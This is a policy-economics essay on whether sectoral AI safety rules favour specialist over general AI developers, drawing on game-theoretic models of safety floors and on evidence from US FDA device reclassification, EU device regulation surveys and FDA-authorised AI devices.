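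Private companies adopt too early because they ignore damage that falls on other people. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose AI could do damage of 5 in social media, of which the platforms would bear 1, and damage of 2 in warehousing, of which the warehouse companies would bear 1.8. If the sectors are otherwise alike, a planner would let the warehouses adopt first, but without intervention the platforms adopt first because they would bear less damage themselves.

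A tax at the same rate in both sectors would delay adoption in both, but the platforms would still adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the companies in them. A tax set separately for each sector can always achieve it, though the government would need detailed information about the damage in each.

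They also consider a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below some level of potential damage can adopt the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. Some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors otherwise benefit equally from the technology. Unlike a uniform tax, a sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt. Combining the sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone.

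This is a good argument for rules that vary by sector, although a horizontal law could achieve the same thing by imposing stricter duties on more dangerous uses. It is not evidence that sectoral rules push AI towards sector-specific systems. The model is about where companies adopt a new technology, and that technology is the same in every sector. A hospital that is not allowed to use it keeps its old methods, because there is no narrower AI for it to buy. Each sector also has only one representative company, so concentration cannot change.

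### When a specialist builds on a general model

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, look inside a single sector and ask which company the rule should bind. Their game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the general developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
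3. The general developer builds a model with some level of safety, or quits.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer, or quits.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has quit, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters to customers, who pay more for a safer product. Call the safety of the general developer's model β₀ and the safety of the finished product β₁. The payoffs are

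general developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the general developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how costly safety is for each company. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

The table sets *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* to 1 and fixes an equal revenue split. Laufer and colleagues work through the game with no floor and with both floors. The other rows follow from their formulas.

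| Safety floor | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on specialist | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on general developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
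| 0.5 on general developer, 1 on specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, which brings final safety to 0.5, so each receives revenue of 0.25 and spends 0.0625.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level it already had. If the general developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49. It would prefer to stop at 0.25, but it could not legally sell the result. It earns 0.0049 by complying and nothing by quitting, so it complies. The general developer's revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, and it no longer spends anything on safety, so its profit rises. The specialist makes almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than before the rule.

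The safety loss can be larger than this. With an equal split, the general developer stops investing when the floor is above 0.375 but no higher than 0.5, so a floor just above 0.375 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Lower floors have no effect. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because the product must then be at least as safe as it was without the rule.

A strict floor on the specialist alone improves safety but leaves the specialist no better off. When the floor is 1, the general developer has to contribute to safety, because otherwise the specialist would quit and both would earn nothing. It contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

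The two floors together work better because, without them, both companies do too little safety work. Each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the resulting revenue. Their combined profit would be highest if each added 0.5, but a promise to do so is not enough. Once the general developer has added its 0.5, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it adds the promised 0.5. A legal floor rules out the lower amount. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

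### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety when safety is the only attribute, costs take the squared form above and both companies receive some of the revenue. The harmful floor is always below the safety level the companies would have chosen without a rule. Under the same conditions, setting requirements for both companies slightly above their unregulated choices makes both better off and the product safer.

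The equal split is a simplification, because the companies would probably renegotiate once they knew about the rule. In the paper's analysis of the 0.49 floor, the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit, which gives the general developer 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88 per cent. The general developer then adds 0.245 of safety and earns about 0.37, while the specialist earns zero. Safety is still 0.49. It would be odd for a specialist to agree to this, but simulations with other standard bargaining models also show safety falling.

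Products also have to be useful, so Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second attribute and solve 49,686 versions of the game by computer. In some versions, weak floors that fall mainly on the specialist still reduce safety. Floors that weigh about equally on both companies can increase the profits of both. When the regulator binds only the specialist, the general developer often puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist.

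A general developer usually supplies many sectors, so a safety standard in one sector can lower safety in others. Suppose two identical specialists in different sectors use the same general model on the terms in the table. With no rule, the general developer adds 0.5, because its work now earns revenue in both sectors, and both products reach a safety level of 0.75. If a regulator imposes a floor of 0.7 in one sector, the general developer does best by cutting its contribution to 0.25. Safety falls to 0.7 in the regulated sector and to 0.5 in the other, where no rule has changed.

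With 20 such sectors, a weak standard in one could reduce safety in the others by only about 5 per cent, because most of the general developer's reasons to invest would remain. A weak standard for a small branch of medicine is therefore unlikely to change how a large AI company builds its models, though weak standards in many sectors at once could do more harm.

The biggest reason to doubt the model is its assumption that customers can tell how safe a product is and will pay for safety. If they can't, neither company has much reason to exceed the legal minimum, and there is little voluntary safety work for a weak rule to displace. The model's warning about weak rules therefore applies best to products whose buyers test them carefully, such as hospital software, and less well to apps that people download for themselves. The model also assumes perfect enforcement.

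### What this means for specialists

Medical device regulators mostly deal with the company that sells the product, so the rows with a floor on the specialist alone are closest to current practice. In all of them, the general developer gains and the specialist loses. This route to concentration differs from the one in the competition claim, which is mainly about the fixed cost of compliance. The rule here requires no paperwork, but the specialist still loses because its supplier can leave it with the safety work.

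The two problems would make each other worse. A specialist earning 0.0049 could not pay a fixed compliance cost of 0.01. The general developer would want to keep it in business, but would need to add only about 0.005 of safety to do so. That would be enough for an established specialist to survive, but not a start-up that still had to recover its development costs, so the market might lose future entrants without any existing company closing.

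A floor on the general developer alone has the opposite effect on profits. The specialist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.3125, because it receives a safer model without paying for the improvement. Small companies that build on general models therefore have a financial reason to support safety rules for their suppliers. A sector regulator often has no authority over those suppliers, so such a rule would probably have to apply across sectors.

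### Competition between specialists

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) adds a second specialist. One provider sells access to its model to two rival companies, such as makers of AI legal assistants. The provider first sets a price for fine-tuning the model and a price for each use. The companies then decide how much of their own data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of their products, and finally set their prices to customers. The provider's computing costs and the cost of staff to prepare the data both rise steadily as the amount of data grows.

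The paper mainly examines policies that make companies compete harder. Let *θ* measure how readily customers switch to the better product. If one company raises its quality by 0.1 and its rival does not, its demand rises by 0.1 × (1 + *θ*) at unchanged prices. When *θ* is 2, demand rises by 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the rival. But if both companies raise their quality by 0.1, each gains only 0.1. Each company therefore has a strong reason to buy more fine-tuning, but much of the advantage cancels out when both do.

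Qian and colleagues find that stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers and raises the provider's profit, while the two downstream companies always earn less. Stronger competition on price helps consumers when computing or data preparation is expensive, but when both are cheap it reduces investment in quality so much that consumers end up worse off. Price competition can also raise the downstream companies' profits, because the provider may respond by lowering its prices.

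These results are about competition policy, not safety standards. The policies that Qian and colleagues have in mind make products easier to compare, as when the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay for advertising its software as a robot lawyer. The model includes no minimum quality and no requirement that a company prove anything before sale.

A safety standard might still have a similar effect if it forced companies to publish comparable test results. Hospitals could then choose the scan reader that missed the fewest bleeds, and its rivals would have to spend more to keep up. A pass mark could have the opposite effect by making every approved product look equally safe. If companies had to publish their results, the paper gives some reason to expect that the general developer would profit at the specialists' expense, as the developer does under a floor on the specialist alone.

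### When a cost redirects invention

None of these models lets a developer choose between two kinds of technology, which is the choice the shift claim is about. The closest economic theory comes from research on pollution. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy in which scientists can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one. They prefer to work on whichever is already ahead, because its products have the larger market, so a dirty technology with a head start tends to extend its lead.

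A tax on the dirty technology, together with subsidies for clean research, can reverse this. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, the policy can be temporary, because the clean technology eventually becomes good enough to attract scientists without support. Delaying the policy makes the transition longer, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using car industry patents from 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, filed more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and fewer on combustion engines. Companies with a history of combustion patents tended to keep filing them, so the same rise in fuel prices need not affect every company equally.

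The car study is evidence that a cost on one technology can redirect invention, but the comparison with AI is loose. Fuel prices affect almost every combustion car a company sells, whereas a medical safety rule affects only a small part of what a general developer sells, and the developer may reasonably ignore it when planning its next model. A specialist whose entire revenue comes from hospitals is more like the carmaker. Sector rules should therefore influence specialists' research more than general developers', unless many sectors tighten their rules together.

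The cost must also fall more heavily on one technology than on the other. Higher fuel prices do this because electric cars use no petrol. A safety standard does it only if general systems are harder to verify, which is also what specialists needed in order to gain in the break-even example.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) extends the theory to technologies whose harms are uncertain. In the model, a fixed number of scientists divide their time between two versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B, which suit different sectors. Each successful round of research improves a version by one step. Using a version may reveal that it is harmful, and the regulator can then ban its use, ban research on it, tax it or make companies pay for harm after it occurs.

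Suppose technology A has advanced two steps and causes harm of 1.5, while technology B has advanced one step and has no known harm. Each step is worth 1. Without regulation, two thirds of sectors use A. A tax equal to the harm cuts A's net value from 2 to 0.5 and its share of sectors to one third. A ban on using A would move all the scientists to B, because nobody could earn anything by improving A. But if both technologies were known to be harmful, banning both would end research.

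Gans finds that the most drastic redirection is often not the best. Liability after the event does at least as well as the tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research is worst because it leaves the harmful technology on sale. Improving a technology known to be harmful can even be worthwhile if its benefits will grow to exceed the harm. A regulator that pushed every developer towards specialist systems might therefore prevent the development of a general system whose benefits would have justified its risks.

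That ranking rests on some generous assumptions. Gans assumes that a technology's harm never exceeds its benefit after two successful rounds of research, and accepts that the case for bans is stronger when it does. Gans also assumes that both the companies that use a technology and those that supply it are liable, whereas in practice the supplier of a general-purpose model may escape liability. Finally, research in the model increases a technology's benefits without reducing its harm, so companies can't respond to a rule by making the harmful technology safer, which would be the obvious response for many AI companies.

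Gans also disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people discover harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans assumes that people learn by using it. If he is right, keeping AI out of hospitals until it has proved safe elsewhere may leave doctors knowing little about the dangers specific to hospitals.

### What the models leave out

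All the models with separate general and specialist developers fix the number of companies. Profits can fall, but no new company can enter, and the concentration index cannot be calculated. With free entry, lower profits would probably mean fewer specialists, unless those profits still covered the cost of starting up. The two companies in Qian and colleagues' model also cannot close, whereas the maker of the therapy chatbot Woebot closed its app in 2025.

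The formal model also has only one general developer. If there were several, a specialist facing the 0.49 floor could leave a supplier that had stopped investing in safety. A rival that still added 0.25 to safety would raise the specialist's earnings from 0.0049 to 0.1875 and would earn 0.1875 itself. Competition between general developers could prevent the weak rule from backfiring if specialists could compare the developers' AI models and switch easily.

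In these models, no company can avoid a rule by changing its product's stated purpose. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a specialist must comply or quit. If it could escape the rule without losing customers by calling its product a wellness app, the companies would behave as if there were no rule. A weak floor would then do no harm, and the pair of floors that doubled safety would have no effect.

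Most importantly for the shift claim, no player chooses between building a narrow model and building on a general one. The worked game gives a rough idea of what that choice might add. Suppose the specialist could build its own model for an extra cost of *F*, with the same costs of safety as before, and keep all the revenue. It would choose safety of 0.5 and earn 0.25 − *F*. With no rule, building its own model is better for the specialist than the partnership only if *F* is below 0.0625, but with a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, it is better for any *F* up to about 0.245.

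A weak sector rule could therefore push specialists towards their own narrow models, because it makes relying on a general developer very unprofitable. This would be a shift in the strong sense, and it could happen even if narrow models were no easier to verify. But a general developer that expected to lose its customer could offer a larger share of the revenue or resume investing in safety, and it could afford to do so for most values of *F* in that range.

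## What happened when medical device rules were loosened in the United States and tightened in Europe

None of the formal models includes companies entering or leaving the market, so none can be used to estimate how many would do so if a safety rule changed. Medical devices provide some direct evidence. Since 1980 the FDA has moved many types of device to lighter rules, while the European Union began applying stricter rules to its whole device industry in 2021. The American evidence is much stronger, because the FDA changed the rules for some devices and not for similar ones.

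### The three device classes

The FDA groups devices into generic types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three classes.

| Class | Example | What the maker must usually do before sale | Average cost | Share of device codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | Register its factory | Small | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Spinal fusion device | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million | 56% |
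| III (high risk) | Extended-wear contact lens | Obtain approval based on clinical evidence | $75 million | About 2% |

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, takes these costs from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, so they are rough estimates. A Class II review also delays a device's sale by about ten months on average.

A markedly new kind of device normally starts in Class III, because nobody yet knows all the ways it might fail. The FDA can move the whole type to a lower class once it has enough evidence from devices in use.

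### Reclassification as a natural experiment

Reclassification helps isolate the effect of regulation, because the same type of device faces strict rules in one year and lighter rules a few years later. Comparing heavily regulated devices with lightly regulated ones would reveal little about that effect, because products as different as heart implants and tongue depressors would attract different companies under any rules.

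A surge in patents after the FDA relaxed its rules would not show that the change caused it if the FDA acted whenever a technology was about to take off. Rogers argues that companies could rarely predict these decisions. The FDA took about ten years to announce lighter rules for daily-wear lenses, largely because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications. It relaxed the rules for a blood test for the drug tacrolimus because it was already doing so for a similar test for another drug. The main moves from Class II to Class I, in 1996 and 1998, followed new legislation, and the FDA chose devices partly on their injury records.

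Rogers examines reclassifications between 1980 and 2015 using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose companies submit one device of some type to the FDA each year before reclassification and five a year afterwards, while submissions of comparable devices rise from one to two. The estimated effect is then 4 − 1 = 3 extra submissions a year. Subtracting the rise in comparable devices removes the effect of changes that affected both groups, such as growth in healthcare spending.

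Rogers uses a "stacked" design, comparing each reclassified device type with its own set of devices and then combining the results. This avoids comparing a newly reclassified device with one whose rules changed earlier and whose patent numbers might still be rising in response. There are three comparison groups: devices with similar figures before the change (the preferred group), devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. In all three, the reclassified and comparison devices followed similar trends before the change.

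The main analysis of moves from Class III to Class II covers only 12 device types, including spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. Rogers leaves out moves that companies requested. Patents on the excluded devices jumped in the year of the announcement, so the companies may have timed their requests to suit their own plans.

### More inventions and more entrants

The table shows Rogers's estimates with the preferred comparison group. All figures are annual averages for one device type.

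| Outcome | Before III to II | Change | Before II to I | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | No data | No data |
| First-time device companies submitting | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Existing device companies entering the type | 0.28 | +1.38 | No data | No data |
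| New companies filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |

Moving medical devices from Class III to Class II raised patents by about 140 per cent and submissions by about 315 per cent. Submissions jumped almost at once, probably because companies had products ready that had not been worth the cost of full approval. Patents rose gradually, which is consistent with companies starting new research. The later patents also received more citations.

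The number of first-time entrants rose by 600 per cent, but from a tiny base of 0.07 a year per device type, or about one new company every 14 years. Across all 12 device types, the estimate implies a rise from slightly less than one new company a year to about six. That is a large change for these markets, but far fewer start-ups than "600 per cent" suggests.

Existing device companies accounted for about three quarters of the extra entry. Such companies can still increase competition, since a maker of hip implants that starts selling spinal implants gives hospitals another supplier. But Rogers does not measure market shares, so we can't tell from the study whether concentration fell. Some of the gains went to very large companies. Rogers links the rule change for soft contact lenses to a patent valued at $930 million and to the rise of Acuvue, a Johnson & Johnson brand.

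The 72 per cent rise in new entry after moves from Class II to Class I is weaker evidence. Makers of Class I devices rarely have to submit them to the FDA, so Rogers counts companies that file patents, and some of those companies may never sell anything. The estimated rise is only about 10 per cent when Rogers uses a logarithmic measure, which gives less weight to device types with very many patents.

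Rogers also reports that moving devices to Class I cut the price of procedures using them by 32 per cent, but the estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27 per cent. It covers 15 device types. Other ways of choosing the procedures or the comparison group give falls of about 13 to 21 per cent. Prices did not clearly change after moves from Class III to Class II.

The price results have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023), used claims from one university hospital system and reported that prices fell by 40 per cent after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version uses a much larger database of insurance claims. Both versions find that lighter rules bring more entry, and that finding deserves more confidence than any particular price figure.

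### Who gained, and whether neighbouring devices lost

The companies with the least regulatory experience responded most. Rogers measures experience by the total time a company has spent waiting for FDA decisions. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by roughly 850 per cent in the least experienced quarter of companies and about 50 per cent in the most experienced. The least experienced companies started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage, but the pattern fits the competition claim. An experienced company already has staff who know what the FDA expects and can apply that knowledge to its next product.

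Patenting also rose most among the smallest third of companies. This result covers only companies listed on the stock market, so these companies are small only relative to other listed companies. Rogers therefore also examined 20 new makers of spinal implants to see whether large companies owned them. Only one was a subsidiary, and other companies bought just two of the 20 over the following 13 years.

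Size and experience were unrelated in Rogers's data. A rich developer of general-purpose AI may likewise know very little about medical regulation, so demanding rules could favour an established device maker over both a start-up and a large AI company.

Rogers found no spillover to similar device types, which is the most important result for the shift claim. If lighter rules for daily-wear lenses had drawn inventors away from extended-wear lenses, patents on extended-wear lenses should have fallen relative to other devices, but Rogers found no such fall. Rogers suggests that inventors are too specialised to move easily, since many are doctors who invent tools for their own field. The rules changed how much companies invented within a device type, but there is no sign that they moved invention from one type to another.

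The claim that sectoral standards push AI towards sector-specific systems depends on developers abandoning one kind of system for another. The medical device evidence offers little support for such a switch, but it does not rule one out for AI, because a software company can adapt a model to another sector more easily than a heart surgeon can start designing contact lenses.

Reclassification did affect the kind of work companies did within a device type. After moves to Class II, patents on catheters and coatings grew especially fast. After moves to Class I, patents on parts such as connectors grew fastest, which Rogers interprets as a sign of modular design and cost-cutting. Approval costs can therefore influence what companies research without leading them to switch products.

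### What happened to safety

The safety results differ for the two kinds of move. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a baseline of 0.25, after moves from Class III to Class II. The other two comparisons showed similar increases that were not statistically significant. Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase, a generous reading of these figures. More patients were probably using the devices, so the rise does not necessarily mean that each device became more dangerous. But Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to counts of procedures, too few to check whether greater use explains the rise.

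Serious injuries appeared to fall after devices moved from Class II to Class I, and Rogers estimates that there were 61 to 71 per cent fewer hospitalisations than would otherwise have occurred. This is surprising because the move removed a safety review. Rogers attributes the fall to liability. In the 1990s, companies that complied with Class II rules could often cite their compliance as a defence when injured patients sued. Class I offered no such defence, so companies had more to lose from selling a dangerous product.

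Two findings support this explanation. Large companies, which have more assets to lose in court, increased their safety-related patents more than small ones did, and their injury record improved more. When the FDA moved over 200 more device types to Class I in 2015, their makers' liability changed little and serious injuries did not fall. New companies also responded faster to the 2015 change, perhaps because they avoided the cost of review without facing more lawsuits.

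The timing is a problem for the explanation, however. In 1996 the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the legal defence for Class II devices generally, so devices that stayed in Class II lost much of the same protection at about the time the main reclassifications began.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a more basic problem with the injury data in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, his slides on an earlier version of the paper. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, just as many device types were moving to Class I. The earlier figures were therefore very low and may be a poor guide to what would have happened later without that change.

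The problem shows in the 2025 estimates, which put the fall in reported hospitalisations at 1.77 a year per device type, although only 0.14 were reported before reclassification. A count can't fall below zero, so most of the estimate must come from reports rising faster among the comparison devices. Rogers answers that reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, and that recalls eventually fell by about half relative to comparison devices. This makes it fairly likely that safety did not get worse, but the size of any improvement is very uncertain.

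The effect on safety also varied with a device type's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II raised the share of reported problems that were serious events if the type was less than about 30 years old, and lowered it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing age was about 63 years. Both ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, but they suggest that safety reviews are most useful while people are still discovering how a product fails.

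Fiedler accepts that reclassification can have large effects on patents and market entry, especially when a device leaves Class III. But he thinks those results likely don't apply very well to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusually safe ones to move. He is somewhat less worried about the moves to Class I, but wonders why the FDA had put those devices in a higher class than supposedly similar ones.

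### The cost of going first

Rogers studies established devices, whose makers can learn from earlier approvals, which the first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA cannot do. Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that pioneers of high-risk devices spent 34 per cent (about 7.2 months) longer in approval than the companies that followed them. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

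Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. The delay may therefore have come more from regulators deciding what evidence to ask for than from their having to understand a new technology. Later companies benefit from that decision without having to wait for it.

Small private companies, those with revenues under $500 million, made 14 per cent of follow-on devices but 7 per cent of truly new ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on Stern's work. This fits Rogers's finding that approval costs weigh most on companies with little money or experience, but it doesn't prove that the delay kept small companies out, since new devices are expensive to develop anyway.

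The first specialist AI developer to seek approval for a new use would therefore pay to work out with the regulator what evidence is required, and a richer company could then get approval at lower cost. A regulator could reduce the first developer's disadvantage by publishing its evidence requirements before anyone applies.

### Europe's tighter rules

The European Union tightened its rules after several scandals. The best known involved Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) also lists problems with metal hip joints and surgical meshes, and attributes such failures to insufficient clinical data and weak supervision of the independent bodies that certify devices.

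The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began applying it in May 2021. A companion regulation for laboratory tests took effect a year later. Both require more evidence than the rules they replaced, as well as new certificates for many existing products. Legislators have repeatedly extended the deadlines for existing devices, partly to avoid shortages, so the full effects are not yet visible.

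The most widely reported figures come from a survey of 470 respondents that the consultancy EY carried out for the Commission. *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), an article from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that 57 per cent had reduced their range of devices. The article says that 17 per cent had stopped making devices entirely, but it also quotes a passage from the study in which 24 per cent had stopped production for the EU market. Neither figure is a count of companies that went out of business.

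Surprisingly, RAPS reports that 69 per cent of large companies had cut their range, compared with 13 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. Large companies have more products to cut, whereas a company with one product must keep it or leave the market. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If those two groups made up the whole sample, almost four fifths of respondents would have to be large companies, even though about 90 per cent of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized. The breakdown is therefore a poor basis for judging which companies suffered more.

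In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 73 of 152 device makers said they had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. Of those, 46 said a product's revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval. Others gave ordinary reasons, such as replacing an old product with a new one.

The median cost of a first product certificate in that survey was €100,000, and the average was about €195,000. If a company earns €20 on each device, it must sell 5,000 to cover the median cost. That is easy for a common surgical tool but perhaps impossible for one used in a few hundred operations a year. The company may survive by dropping the rarer product, but patients then lose a choice even though the number of companies stays the same.

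### Software makers and the limits of surveys

The evidence closest to AI comes from a survey of medical software makers. For *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, Svempe (2026) emailed 691 contacts and received 35 replies, 31 of them from small or medium-sized companies. Of all 35 respondents, 31 said the extra cost had a significant or severe effect on them. Six had cancelled a launch, and eight had dropped at least one product.

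The new rules moved some software into a higher risk class, which might have allowed a comparison like Rogers's. Svempe found no statistically significant difference in reported burden between companies whose products moved up from the lowest class and those whose products did not, but the survey had so few replies that it could easily have missed a real difference.

Trade associations have published more dramatic figures. BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025) is a survey of 245 manufacturers, mostly German. The associations wanted evidence for changing the rules, and companies with complaints may have been more willing to reply. The table separates what companies in these surveys said they had done from what they said they might do.

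| Survey | Already done | Planned or under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| EY, for the Commission | 57% reduced their range; 17% or 24% stopped production | |
| Austrian National Public Health Institute | 73 of 152 device makers stopped supplying some devices | |
| Svempe | 8 of the 23 companies with more than one product dropped at least one | 10 of 35 may close |
| Trade associations | 53% cut research projects; 40% kept innovations off the EU market | 34% of those with EU factories may move some or all production |

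The figures on the right are much weaker evidence of exit. A company that is "considering" closure may still be trading in ten years, and the companies planning to move factories also complained about energy prices and labour costs. Even the figures in the middle column are self-reported, and a company that has already closed is unlikely to answer a survey.

Delays to the EU's central device database make it difficult to count how many companies and products left the market. The surveys have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the pandemic or ordinary product turnover.

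The European Commission (2025) nevertheless concluded, when it proposed simpler rules in December 2025, that weaknesses in the regulations reduce the availability of devices, hinder innovation and harm the competitiveness of manufacturers, especially smaller ones. This conclusion carries some weight because the Commission had proposed the stricter rules itself. The surveys of manufacturers provide very little evidence on whether those rules have prevented injuries, which was their main purpose.

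Some of the lost launches may also have gone to other countries. Citeline's *Study*, a trade press article, reports an industry survey in which the number of large device makers choosing the EU for their first launch fell by 33 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for smaller ones. Large companies may find it easier to launch elsewhere. A fall in European launches therefore does not show that invention fell or that small companies lost ground to large ones.

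### When approval helps an unknown company

Safety rules can also help small companies by giving buyers a reason to trust them. Suppose a hospital gains $100,000 from a device that works and loses $150,000 on one that does not. If it thinks an unknown company's device has a 50 per cent chance of working, it expects to lose $25,000 by buying it. If it thinks a famous company's device has a 90 per cent chance of working, it expects to gain $75,000. The hospital will buy the famous company's device even if the unknown company's is just as good.

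If the regulator rejects enough bad devices that 90 per cent of approved ones work, the hospital can expect the same $75,000 from either company. Approval then makes the market more competitive, provided the unknown company can afford to get approved. Rogers's 2023 draft attributes this argument to Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who suggest that regulation can encourage entry by raising confidence in lesser-known companies.

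Rogers's results suggest that, for established devices, the savings from lighter rules mattered more than any loss of confidence among buyers. Devices moving from Class III to Class II still needed FDA clearance, so they kept much of the assurance that review gives buyers, at less expense. Moving to Class I usually removed the review altogether, yet the number of new companies filing patents still rose. Hospitals probably did not need the FDA's help to judge a familiar product such as ventilator tubing.

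Testing should be more valuable when nobody knows whether a product works. Rogers supports reviewing groundbreaking devices before sale, citing Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), a study of high-risk heart devices. Fiedler considers Rogers's findings on patents and market entry broadly consistent with Grennan and Town's comparison of Europe and the United States. Both studies can be right, because strict testing may be worthwhile for a new heart implant but wasteful for a lens that people have worn safely for decades.

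The value of approval also depends on the customer. Only eight of the 35 software makers in Svempe's survey thought European certification was worthwhile when selling to individuals. Between 21 and 24 thought so when the buyer was a medical professional, an institution, a government body or an insurer. The company that makes the report writer sells to hospitals, so approval could help it gain customers. A company selling a chatbot to the public has less to gain from approval and more reason to keep its stated purpose outside medicine.

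### How much applies to AI

Rogers's strongest results concern devices that had been on sale for years under stable definitions. Unlike a contact lens, a general-purpose AI model can gain new abilities when its maker releases an update, and a company may replace the model inside a medical product long before regulators have decades of evidence about it. The finding that lighter rules did little harm to safety is therefore a weak argument for relaxing the rules on new AI products, and the estimates by age point against doing so.

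The results on entry probably apply more widely, because they depend on costs that AI companies also face. Clinical evidence is expensive for both implants and software. If stricter rules have roughly the opposite effect to lighter ones, they would reduce the number of both specialist AI products and new companies. The effects may not be exactly opposite, since existing companies might already have paid for approval and could keep selling, while newcomers would face the full cost.

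All the companies making the same type of device faced the same rule change, but stricter device rules might bind the maker of an AI scan reader and not the maker of a chatbot that competes with it. This makes it harder to argue that safety standards push AI towards sector-specific systems. Specialists could still gain if hospitals insisted on approved products, but the device studies did not test that kind of competition.

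## AI health products under United States medical device rules

Medical AI is the closest thing to a direct test of whether sectoral safety standards push AI towards sector-specific systems. The FDA was enforcing its device rules long before general-purpose models existed, and general chatbots now do some of the same work as authorised products. But nobody has run a study like Rogers's on AI devices, so the evidence consists of counts and individual cases.

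### Why most authorised AI devices are narrow

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, dates the first to 1995 and reports that most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. A typical device does a single job, like the scan reader.

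The rules give companies a reason to make single-purpose products. Most AI devices reached the market through 510(k), the procedure for showing substantial equivalence to an existing device. The maker of a new program for detecting bleeding in brain scans can cite an earlier one. An assistant that answers any medical question has no such predecessor, so its maker would need a slower or more demanding route.

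The technology of the time could explain the same pattern, since no general-purpose model could detect bleeding in a brain scan in 2015.

A better comparison is between regulated and unregulated uses of today's models. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes several kinds of health software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools (which produce text, images or other content) are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on jobs such as streamlining paperwork while they wait to learn what evidence the FDA wants.

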